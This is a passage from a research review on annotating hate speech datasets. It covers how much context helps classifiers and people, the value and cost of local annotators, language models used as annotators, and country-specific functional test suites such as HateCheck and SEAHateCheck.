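Adding the title improved F1 for offensiveness by 0.2 points, to about 0.77. When the classifier had to choose among 27 target groups for comments already known to target a group, the title raised macro F1 by 13.1 points, from about 0.43 to 0.56. The title therefore helped the classifier much more in identifying who was being insulted than in recognising an insult. This matters more for detecting hate speech, which is defined partly by its target, than for detecting offensive language in general.

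A comment's target can also remain unclear even with the headline. One KOLD comment, "Snap out of it", appears under a headline about Korean civic organisations calling for the protection of Afghan refugees. The writer could be addressing the organisations, the government or anyone who agrees with them. The dataset labels the comment as offensive but untargeted.

### Why classifiers don't always benefit

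The results for classifiers look inconsistent at first.

| Study | Context added | Measure | Without context | With context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | parent comment | AUC for toxicity | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Yu and colleagues | parent comment | average F1 for three labels | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Pérez and colleagues | news outlet's tweet | F1 for hate | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Jeong and colleagues | title | F1 for offensiveness | 0.77 | 0.77 |
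| Jeong and colleagues | title | macro F1 for 27 target groups | 0.43 | 0.56 |

AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The figures from Pavlopoulos and colleagues are for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. They also tried several other classifiers and found no evidence that context helped. But each of their test sets contained only about 30 toxic comments, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

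The evidence from Yu and colleagues is also weaker than the table suggests. Compared with a text-only classifier without additional training, only classifiers that had both the parent and additional training showed a statistically significant improvement. With the same additional training, the text-only classifier reached 0.61 and the one with the parent reached 0.64.

Gains are small mainly because most posts don't need the context. If context changes 5% of the labels, a classifier that ignores it loses at most about five points of accuracy. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos and colleagues (2021) measured how much people's toxicity ratings of each comment changed when they saw the parent comment. They conclude that the benefit of context may show only on comments whose ratings changed enough, because the others dominate an ordinary test set. They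 also trained software to find such comments so that future datasets could include more of them.

Classifiers with and without context also need to be compared on the same labels. In the Twitter study, the best classifier's F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 without the thread and 0.57 with it, but Menini and colleagues tested the first version on labels from annotators who had seen the tweets alone and the second on labels from annotators who had seen the threads. The lower score shows that the second set of labels was harder to predict, probably because swearing was no longer such a good clue, and not that context does harm. To find out whether the thread helped, they would have had to test a text-only classifier on the second set of labels.

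More context isn't always better. In the Argentine study, the full article was less useful than the tweet alone. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of people abusing chatbots, found that two simple types of classifier got worse as they received more of the conversation. The important clue may get lost in a long text, particularly if there is little training data. People can have the same difficulty. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowdworkers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them all. The team therefore showed only the parent comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. This made the workers read the parent comment, but may also have influenced their ratings.

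Some of the earlier gains may not carry over to other datasets. According to the review in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Gao and Huang gained five F1 points in 2017 by adding usernames and article titles to Fox News comments. But the comments came from only ten articles, and a username may simply help a classifier recognise a frequent offender.

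### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments conflict on whether context helps classifiers. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four classifiers on tweets paired with replies and found that information from the parent tweet substantially improved detection of abusive replies. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, found almost no benefit.

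Dencker and colleagues trained four multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of posts and replies in English and Danish to classify whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the parent post. Adding the parent post raised the best model's average F1 from 0.816 to 0.820. Two other models improved by a similar amount, and one fell by two points. For hateful replies alone, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67 in the best model but fell in the other three, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37.

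These were fairly small models that the team had trained for the task. Large language models can read a whole conversation without that training, so we might expect them to make better use of it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this with seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, which crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity without seeing the parent comments.

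The models often wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowdworkers considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with at least four such words. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies made Haiku less likely to flag them. Because people address each other more often deep in a thread, toxicity in Haiku's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while in the crowdworkers' labels it fell by 0.12.

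Among replies, including the parent post didn't bring either model's trend closer to the crowdworkers', even though the parent shows that "you" is just the person the writer is answering. Haiku's trend exceeded the crowdworkers' by 1.29 points per level without the parent and by 1.59 with it. For Sonnet, the difference was 1.41 without the parent and 1.42 with it.

The crowdworkers hadn't seen the parent comments, so their labels may be a poor standard. For 9,903 of the replies, Xenos and colleagues had collected labels from people who had seen the parents, so Yue and Vance also used those. Compared with these labels, Haiku's trend was even further off, by 2.05 points per level. The people who saw the parents called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, whereas the original crowdworkers called 7.2% toxic. The two sets of labels came from different people, so context may not explain the whole difference.

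Seeing the parent comment can affect people and models in opposite ways. People who hadn't seen the parents were 2.5 times as likely to label a reply toxic if it answered a toxic comment rather than a harmless one. For people who had seen them, the ratio was 3.4. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 without the parent to 1.24 with it. Yue and Vance suggest that models rate a toxic reply as milder when it appears next to another toxic comment.

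Older classifiers often gained little from context because they were trained on too few examples in which it mattered. Context clearly affects the labels that current language models produce, but not always in the way it affects people's. A dataset builder who adds the parent post to a prompt should therefore check the model's labels against those of people who read the same conversation. The study by Yue and Vance is about toxicity and mainly examines trends across threads, so it doesn't show how much the parent post helps with a case like the remark about the brick.

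### What the conversation leaves out

A conversation can show who "they" are or whether two people are joking, but it rarely supplies background knowledge.

In the Argentine dataset, one headline reports that social movements have blocked 9 de Julio Avenue to demand a minimum wage. One reply insults them and tells them to get to work, and it is labelled as hatred of a social class. The headline shows who the reply is aimed at. But an outsider may not know that in Argentina "social movements" often means organisations of unemployed and informal workers, or that telling them to get to work implies that they live on welfare. Without knowing this, an outsider could read the reply as a driver's anger about the traffic.

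Another headline is about a prosecutor entering an area controlled by Mapuches. A commenter insists that the people there are criminals, not Mapuches, and wants them shot. Anyone can see the call for violence, but only readers who know that the Mapuche are an indigenous people of Argentina and Chile can recognise an attack on an ethnic group. It also helps to know that opponents of Mapuche land claims often deny that the claimants are really indigenous.

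The six Argentine annotators presumably knew all this, and most of KOLD's annotators probably had similar knowledge of Korea. The two studies therefore show that a headline helps predict the labels of people who already have the background knowledge, but not that it would be enough for an outside annotator.

The dataset of Dencker and colleagues comes closer to testing outsiders. Five Danish students labelled English tweets, mostly about American politics, and could see the tweet each one replied to. Their agreement on hate (alpha) was 0.46, compared with 0.58 when a different group of Danish students labelled Danish tweets. This might mean that the American references were harder for them, but agreement on constructive speech was higher for the English tweets (0.45) than for the Danish ones (0.36). The tweets and the annotators also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of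 local knowledge.

A better test would be to show annotators in all five CREHate countries the threads and videos that Lee and colleagues left out. The countries' labels should move closer together if the missing conversation caused much of their disagreement, but the differences should remain if the main cause was missing background knowledge. They could even grow, because a clue in a thread may help only those who know the country well enough to recognise it.

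Replies to a post might be more useful to outsiders than what came before it. Someone may object to a slur or explain a joke, and the comments on the Knin cartoon showed that viewers understood the rats to represent Serbs. In their experiments, Pavlopoulos, Menini, Yu and their colleagues showed annotators only earlier material. However, annotators who see later replies might copy other readers' reactions instead of judging the post themselves.

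Many posts have no earlier conversation to restore. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only about half of the tweets in the original dataset, and only one in six of those had an earlier tweet in the thread. Abusive tweets were more likely to have disappeared than others (61% compared with 45%), and deleted messages had left gaps in some of the remaining threads.

A short written explanation of each post could similarly give annotators the background knowledge they lack, as in the experiment proposed earlier. A brief literature search found no study that gave outside annotators such notes and measured how their labels changed, although one may exist. Taylor and colleagues came close with their experiment on code words, but they deliberately withheld the meanings from their annotators. Researchers have also tried supplying background facts to language models, as a later section explains.

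*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites an experiment in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly adjusted their opinions to match it. A definition gives annotators a standard to apply, but it doesn't supply facts they lack.

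## What local annotators contribute

The main remedy dataset builders have tried is to put local people in charge of finding and labelling posts. This can help because local people know which words to search for, understand more of the posts they find, and judge those posts by local standards. Most projects have the same people do all of this work, so when a dataset improves, researchers can't tell which of these advantages improved it.

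If local knowledge helps mainly in choosing search terms, a team with little money may need a local expert for only a few days, but if the benefit comes from understanding the posts, local annotators have to read every one.

### Better search terms

*HERDPhobia* (2022) is a dataset of hate against the Fulani, an ethnic group in Nigeria. Its tweets came from a search for three words: "Fulani", "cow" and "herdsmen". Many Fulani keep cattle, and fighting between herders and farmers has killed thousands of Nigerians, so a tweet about cows may really be about an ethnic group. An outsider choosing search terms would probably leave out "cow" and "herdsmen", because neither is an insult.

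Native speakers helped find the tweets for AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages. Twitter's data service supported only two of them, Amharic and Tigrinya, so Muhammad and colleagues searched by keywords, hashtags, locations and usernames. Where a trial found too little hate, they asked native speakers for more hateful, abusive or controversial words. They also contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit words through an anonymous form. The team added terms from two published lists, and native speakers checked the results. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from the profiles of public figures who often posted abuse.

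Language models can now suggest search terms too. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied how YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria refer to gender. They used the language model Grok 4 to expand their keyword lists, and three reviewers per country then checked each term and proposed missing ones. Of the 1,530 entries in the final lists, only 776 appeared in the collected comments. The share was 64% for India but about 37% for Kenya and Nigeria, perhaps because the team had about 20 times as many comments from India. Still, about 66% of the comments found with the lists referred to gender, compared with about 30% of randomly chosen comments.

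Even a keyword list written for one country can miss almost all the hate there. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) compiled 89 hateful words and 45 names for groups that Nigerians often attack. They used these terms to find some of their training tweets, and separately had annotators label 30,000 random Nigerian tweets. Only 0.16% of the random tweets, or about 48, were hateful, and 94% of those contained none of the listed terms.

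The way test posts are chosen affects how good a classifier looks. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision as it flags more and more posts. The best results were 83% to 90% on tweets chosen in ways that favour hate, but 34% on random tweets. Some of that drop was inevitable, because hate is much rarer among random tweets. But a team that tests a classifier only on posts found with local keywords will still overestimate how well it will work on random posts.

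### Agreement in AfriHate

Muhammad and colleagues couldn't recruit on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where speakers of most African languages are hard to find. They trained native speakers instead, and appointed another native speaker for each language to check the labels. Three to 11 people worked on each language, and three or four labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral.

Trial samples in eight of the languages contained too few hateful or abusive tweets, so the team added a round before labelling, which it called pre-annotation. Annotators went through separate pools of tweets and picked out those that looked hateful or abusive. Several people then labelled the combined selections.

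| Pre-annotation | Kappa for each language | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Kinyarwanda 0.81, Zulu 0.81, Igbo 0.80, Hausa 0.75, Twi 0.75, Nigerian Pidgin 0.65, Xhosa 0.62, Moroccan Arabic 0.61 | 0.73 |
| No | Algerian Arabic 0.68, Yoruba 0.68, Amharic 0.63, Oromo 0.63, Swahili 0.55, Somali 0.46, Tigrinya 0.46 | 0.58 |

These figures are high for hate speech, but the native speakers' understanding may not be the only reason. Agreement was higher, on average, in the languages with pre-annotation, and Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu to this step. They attribute the high agreement in Kinyarwanda and Twi to the hand-picked tweets.

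Pre-selection raises agreement because a person skimming a pool of tweets will mostly pick obvious insults, which other annotators will also recognize as insults. Those annotators may never see a veiled tweet like the rainbow comment. Pre-selection therefore tends to remove the posts for which local knowledge matters most, so the remaining tweets are a poor test of that knowledge.

The pre-annotation label also counted as a fourth vote on each tweet. In seven of the eight languages, the team totaled three people, so some of them voted twice on the same tweet unless that total excludes the people who picked the tweets.

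The choice of kappa matters as well. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, the "free-marginal" kappa in AfriHate assumes that people guessing at random would choose each label equally often, so with three labels chance agreement is always a third. The difference is large for Twi, where about 84% of the final labels are "abusive". A free-marginal kappa of 0.75 means that pairs of annotators agreed about 83% of the time. Using the final labels to approximate the shares of votes, chance agreement under Fleiss' method would be about 72%, so

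Fleiss' kappa ≈ (0.83 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.4

The true value may be somewhat higher, because the final labels don't show minority votes. For Kinyarwanda, where the three labels are more evenly spread, the same calculation gives about 0.80, close to the published figure. The Kinyarwanda annotators therefore agreed much more often than they would by chance. The Twi annotators mostly agreed on labelling tweets as abusive, and those tweets had been chosen because they were abusive.

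AfriHate counts hatred of people for their politics as hate speech, and politics was the target of about three quarters of its hateful tweets in Tigrinya. Under CREHate's definition, many of those tweets might have counted as non-hate, like the South African comment about the EFF. Any difference in the amount of hate between the two datasets would therefore partly reflect their definitions.

### Fact-checkers as annotators

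Local people had even more control over XtremeSpeech. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, worked with 13 independent fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The fact-checkers helped design the labels, chose where to look, and collected and labelled 20,297 passages they found on social media and in messaging groups. They gave the project access to WhatsApp and Telegram groups, which a keyword search of public posts wouldn't reach.

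One Kenyan post claims that certain horrible things "can only be found in Luo Nyanza". The Luo are an ethnic group and Nyanza is a region of Kenya, so the post blames the Luo for these things. An outsider might read it as a complaint about crime in some district. Maronikolakis and colleagues argue that only people deeply rooted in Kenya can find such posts and understand their significance.

The fact-checkers sorted passages by severity. "Derogatory" speech is disrespectful, "exclusionary" speech calls for or implies shutting out a vulnerable group, and "dangerous" speech has a reasonable chance of harming the group. They had no neutral label because they collected only extreme speech. To measure agreement, a second fact-checker from the same country labelled 2,500 passages per country without seeing the first label.

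| Country | Same severity label | Kappa for severity | Kappa for target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| All four | 63.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The fact-checkers agreed fairly well about who was under attack, but poorly about how serious the attack was. This suggests that living in the same country gave them a shared understanding of the posts without giving them a shared standard. The Indian figures are the clearest example. (Brazil's low kappa for severity is partly due to its labels, more than 90% of which are "derogatory".)

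Missing context probably also lowered agreement on severity. To call a passage dangerous, an annotator had to judge whether the speaker had great influence over the audience and an effective way of spreading the message. The person who found the passage could often see who had posted it and where, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. The two agreed only 19% of the time on passages labelled dangerous.

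Differences between countries in the number of dangerous passages are hard to interpret. Fact-checkers labelled 1,361 Indian passages dangerous but only 16 German ones. Maronikolakis and colleagues cite Germany's stricter regulation of speech as a reason. But the Indian fact-checkers agreed on only about 5% of the dangerous passages, so a different group could have produced a very different total.

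Local involvement exposed a fault in the labels. The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about whether to call the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, large ethnic groups that held political power at the time, ethnic minorities. One did, because politics often set them against everyone else. The other didn't, because they were among the country's largest groups and well represented in government. After discussing it, the team added the label "large ethnic group" and had the fact-checkers review the affected passages. The new label applied to 45% of the Kenyan passages aimed at social groups, more than any other label. A foreign team with a fixed list of minorities might have put all of these passages in the wrong category.

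### The limits of nationality

People from the same country can know different things. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) notes that Nigerians speak more than 522 languages, with Hausa dominant in the north, Yoruba in the west and Igbo in the east. A Yoruba speaker from Lagos may be an outsider when annotating a Hausa tweet, and northerners and southerners can read "aboki" differently even when they share a language.

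Annotators from different cities in the same country can also read the same wording differently. When annotators reviewed Indonesian test sentences for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a project on hate speech in Southeast Asia, those from Jakarta found the word "dan" ("and") too formal for a casual post, but those from Surabaya didn't. This difference is harmless, but insults and nicknames can vary between cities too.

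Annotators' age also affects which references they understand. Most of CREHate's South African annotators were too young to remember life under apartheid. They could easily have learned the phrase "rainbow nation" at school, but they might miss an allusion to a 1980s politician that their parents would recognise.

Tonneau and colleagues tried to cover some of Nigeria's diversity by recruiting one annotator from each of four large ethnic groups (Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani). Three of the four labelled each tweet, following detailed guidelines, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.70. This design makes it more likely that an annotator will recognise a reference. But if only the Igbo annotator understands a tweet about Biafra, the other two can still outvote them. And if tweets are assigned at random, the Igbo annotator won't see a quarter of them.

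Koch and colleagues had three people in each country label 3,200 comments. The annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. Agreement on the combined label, measured by alpha, was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. For 306 Nigerian comments, at least two annotators agreed that the comment referred to gender, but no two agreed on how it treated gender. This happened with only 14 comments in India and 42 in Kenya.

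Some of the difficult comments used familiar phrases such as "big boy" and "man must hustle". An annotator can know what "man must hustle" means and still be unsure whether it describes how men live or prescribes how they should live. That uncertainty is more about interpretation or standards than missing knowledge. Language may also have contributed, since the panels didn't speak every language in the comments and could use translation tools. With only three annotators per country, one person who applied the guidelines unusually could have lowered Nigeria's score, so the score is weak evidence about Nigerians in general.

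Dataset builders who want annotators with local knowledge should therefore ask about more than nationality, for example where annotators grew up, which languages they speak and which local news they follow. A short test on local references would be better still, because it measures knowledge directly. Existing datasets rarely include enough information to check afterwards whether annotators had local knowledge. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 32 reported annotators' languages, three their political leanings and six their sexual orientation.

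### Disagreement within a targeted group

A straight annotator from the right country may still lack the knowledge needed to judge a post that targets gay people. Suvarna and colleagues propose deferring to members of the targeted group, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* shows that this is difficult when a post contains a reclaimed slur.

The researchers recruited 21 people through professional networks for black, LGBTQ+ and female AI researchers. Six people labelled 100 posts with the n-word, six labelled 100 with the f-word (a slur for gay men), and nine labelled 100 with the b-word (a slur for women). Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they worked on. They said whether each use was derogatory and whether it was reclaimed. They also said whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group and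 then that the writer didn't. The table gives alpha for each question.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Who is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the writer is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the writer is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

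Agreement was low on every question. If nearly all the annotators wanted to report outsiders who used the n-word, the correction for chance may partly explain the negative figure.

Some of the disagreement came from annotators not knowing a reference or a slang term. One post with the b-word mentioned "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, while another thought the post was nonsense. Several posts used the f-word to mean cigarettes, as in British and Australian slang, which could baffle an annotator who had never heard this use.

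Other differences were about values. In interviews with seven of the annotators, a trans person said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men. Interviewees who discussed the b-word said older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to reclaim it. Someone who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs there more often than the n-word.

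The paper concludes that labels from members of the targeted group are not enough to produce a reliable standard. Its results support this for a handful of people reading isolated posts about reclaimed slurs. They don't show that membership is unhelpful, because no outsiders labelled the same posts. The annotators also had no training, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was about as low as the kappa of 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found among annotators who gave personal opinions without guidelines. Because the annotators came from several countries, the study also mixed differences within a community with differences between places. For example, a black American may know more about how black Americans use the n-word than a black Nigerian does.

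The best annotators for a post about a minority in a particular country may be members of that minority who live there. They won't always agree with each other, and for many groups a dataset builder will find only a few of them.

### Language models as substitute annotators

Because local annotators are scarce, researchers have also tried using language models in their place. For his audit of Singaporean comments from 2025, Ferrara had 1.76 million that mentioned one of eleven groups, far too many for people to label. He first compared labels from eight open models with human labels for 211 comments chosen from ambiguous cases.

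The last column below is calculated here from the figures in his paper. It divides each model's recall by its precision, which gives the number of comments the model flagged for each comment that people labeled hateful.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Kappa with human labels | Flags per 100 hateful comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 58 |
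| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 59 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 195 |

Using Gemma would produce an estimate of hate more than five times as high as using Mistral on the same comments. Ferrara concludes that no single model can establish how much hate there is, and he treats comparisons between groups and languages as more reliable than totals. Phi-4's total was close to the human total only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. It was wrong about 37% of the comments it flagged and missed 38% of the hateful ones.

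Phi-4 did much better on a separate random sample of 89 comments, where it matched the human label 95% of the time. This is compatible with the other result because ordinary comments are easier than ambiguous ones. Kappa was 1.00 for English, 0.89 for Chinese and 0.65 for Malay, but each language had so few comments that a couple of different answers could change these figures considerably. All eight models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may do better.

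A more basic difficulty is that the models labelled machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments. If the translator turns a local nickname into an ordinary English noun, even a model that could interpret the original nickname can't recognise it. When people checked the comments in the original language, their labels agreed only moderately with the ones based on translations (kappa 0.56).

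Ferrara's main claim is that the targets of hate are local while its framing is largely shared. This fits the XtremeSpeech results, where target groups varied greatly between countries. Within Singapore, hateful English comments most often targeted Muslims, mainland Chinese people and LGBTQ people. Comments in Chinese focused on mainland Chinese people and Chinese Singaporeans, and comments in Malay focused on religion and LGBTQ people. The kind of threat that comments described depended mostly on the target. Of the hateful comments about Christians, 63% described a religious threat, while the most common complaint about migrant workers and Indian professionals was economic.

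If that is right, a dataset builder should use local experts mainly to identify targets, because outsiders can often recognise the accusation. But the evidence that framing is shared is weaker than the evidence that targets differ. The same model assigned the frames and moral values in all three languages, working from English text, so its labels may make the comments look more alike than they did to their readers. Repeating the analysis with a second model helps only if that model doesn't have the same biases, and people checked the labels on just 30 comments. The framing was also only partly shared, since appeals to purity and disgust appeared in 55% of the hateful English comments and 75% of the Malay ones. Since all the comments came from pages followed in Singapore, the results may not extend to countries with less in common.

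### What local annotation costs

Maronikolakis and colleagues paid the fact-checkers €1.50 for each passage they collected and labelled, or about €30,000 for the whole dataset. A large research grant can cover that, but the number of suitable people is often the bigger constraint. Seven of the AfriHate languages, for example, had only three annotators each, so if one had a blind spot, only two others could notice it.

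When the panel is small, each annotator also has to read more abuse. The four NaijaHate annotators labelled an average of about 27,000 tweets each. Most were harmless, but pre-selection and keyword searches increase the share that are abusive. Local annotators may find the abuse harder to bear than outsiders do, because they understand it and because some of it is about their own families and neighbours.

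Koch and colleagues warned their annotators about the content, let them take breaks and encouraged them to contact the team about distressing comments. Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage and allowed annotators to quit at any time. These precautions are sensible, but annotators who quit are hard to replace when only a few people can do the job. In the study of reclaimed slurs, only 21 of the 54 volunteers finished the labelling. Distress may not have been the main reason the others didn't finish, since the task was also long and paid a $45 gift card.

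A team could make better use of scarce local annotators by giving them fewer posts that anyone can understand. Outside annotators could label openly abusive posts under detailed guidelines, while local annotators read posts that mention local names, places or events, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because outsiders would probably not realise that they needed help with the rainbow comment.

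## Test suites written for particular countries

Local experts can also write test cases instead of labelling other people's posts. The label is then much less open to dispute, because the writer decided in advance what the case means and whom it attacks. Researchers have built several suites of such cases, and the newest cover countries in Southeast Asia.

### How a functional test works

A functional test checks whether a classifier can handle one kind of expression. The method comes from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the ones they expect. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to hate speech detection in English.

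HateCheck's test for openly expressed hatred includes the template "I hate [IDENTITY]", which is filled in with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The expected label for all seven sentences is hate. A separate test includes the template "I love [IDENTITY]", with the expected label non-hate. A classifier that flags every mention of immigrants will label the hateful sentence correctly and the friendly one incorrectly. An overall F1 score would show that the classifier makes mistakes, but not which ones.

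HateCheck has 18 tests for hate and 11 for harmless content that contrasts with it. To decide what to test, its developers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who dealt with online hate at British, German and American organisations. Several worried that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate to condemn it, so the suite includes tests for this kind of counter-speech.

In December 2020, Google's Perspective labelled 90% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. It was right on 4% of negated sentences such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". Since many cases differ only in the group they name, the suite can also show whether a classifier protects some groups less than others. One classifier, trained on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets, labelled 35% of these cases correctly when they were about women and 69% to 74% when they were about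 any other group.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A classifier could classify every sentence about immigrants correctly and still misclassify the rainbow comment.

### From English to Singapore

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. Native-speaking experts adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and the seven target groups varied by language. Women are a target group in all ten languages, but lower-caste people only in Hindi.

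The team left out two of the English tests, one for reclaimed slurs and one for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. These two tests probably depended most on knowing how a community uses a word. The remaining tests mostly match the English ones, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that they based their selection partly on interviews in an "anglo-centric setting". People who deal with online hate in Cairo or Delhi might have named different problems.

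*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapts the tests to Singapore and covers Singlish (the country's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The protected categories come from Singapore's laws on religious harmony and harmful speech, and local experts named the target groups and common slurs. ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted many of the templates, which bilingual translators then corrected or rewrote.

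Even simple templates can change in translation. Malay has no direct equivalent of the English f-word, so the translators turned a sentence telling someone to "f*** off forever" into one telling them to die forever, which is arguably harsher. A model's English and Malay scores on the same test are therefore not strictly comparable.

Ng and colleagues tested five models that were small even by 2024 standards. After training on English hate speech datasets, the models correctly labelled an average of 98% of the harmless cases but only 11% of the hateful ones. Adding Mandarin and Malay posts to the training data raised accuracy on hateful cases to 41% but lowered accuracy on harmless cases to 78%.

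### Building SEAHateCheck

*SEAHateCheck* extends this work to Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In each country, two experts with backgrounds in sociology and linguistics consulted national legislation and proposed categories of people to protect. Religion, ethnicity, and gender or sexual orientation were included in all four countries. People living with HIV were included in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers only in Thailand.

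Using national law to choose the protected groups gives the builders a public reason for including each one, which is useful when people disagree about who deserves protection. But a group may face abuse for years before any law mentions it, and the builders list this as a major limitation. They used national law only to decide who was protected. They took their definition of hate speech from HateCheck, which defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

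The team translated 655 English templates, covering 22 tests, into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drafted the Indonesian versions, and two native speakers edited them. For the other languages, translators and local experts began by translating one template per test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then drafted later batches, with the approved translations as examples, and two translators per language selected, edited or replaced the drafts. Local experts also listed 10 to 15 common slurs per language. Filling the slots in the templates produced more than 31,000 test cases.

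Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 cases. They labelled each case hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical, and could flag it as unnatural or as needing more context. The team kept a case only if all three chose the expected label and nobody flagged it, which left 13,579 cases, or 83%.

The annotators' comments show why this check was necessary. Thai annotators found some of the slurs too mild to make a sentence hateful. Vietnamese annotators objected to filling the template "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]" with words for children, since refusing to date children isn't hateful. The tone of some Tagalog phrases was unclear without more context.

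The four suites treated such problems differently.

| Suite | Languages | Cases checked | Cases kept | Condition for keeping a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateCheck | English | 3,901 | 3,728 | at least four of five annotators chose the expected label |
| Multilingual HateCheck | ten languages | 36,582 | 36,582 | none |
| SGHateCheck | Singlish, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil | 10,926 | 10,394 | the majority chose the expected label |
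| SEAHateCheck | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | 16,415 | 13,579 | all three chose the expected label and nobody flagged the case |

HateCheck removed disputed cases and every other case made from the same templates. Multilingual HateCheck kept its disputed cases because its experts concluded that most of the disagreement came from annotators failing to apply the guidelines. It marked these cases so that other researchers could remove them.

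SEAHateCheck's requirement that three annotators agree is strict, but the annotators may have shared some gaps in their knowledge because their backgrounds were similar. They were students or recent graduates in their twenties, and all the Thai annotators spoke Bangkok Thai.

Because templates can sound stiff, the team also had SEA-LION, a language model developed for Southeast Asia, write 19,802 more cases. They gave the model a few approved cases as examples and told it to write casually and use local slang. Native speakers checked only 100 of the generated cases per language, and 72% of those met the standard. In Indonesian, annotators judged that a case belonged to the test it was written for in fewer than half of their ratings. The generated cases add variety, but a wrong answer on one is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the tested model than a wrong answer on a template case.

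### Scores by language

The team tested 12 models zero-shot, giving each a definition of hate speech and a list of protected characteristics. All 12 date from 2024 or January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The table shows F1 on the translated cases for the four strongest models and two weaker ones, along with the average for all 12.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
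| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| SEA-LION v3 (based on Gemma 2) | 78.8 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Pangea 7B | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 |

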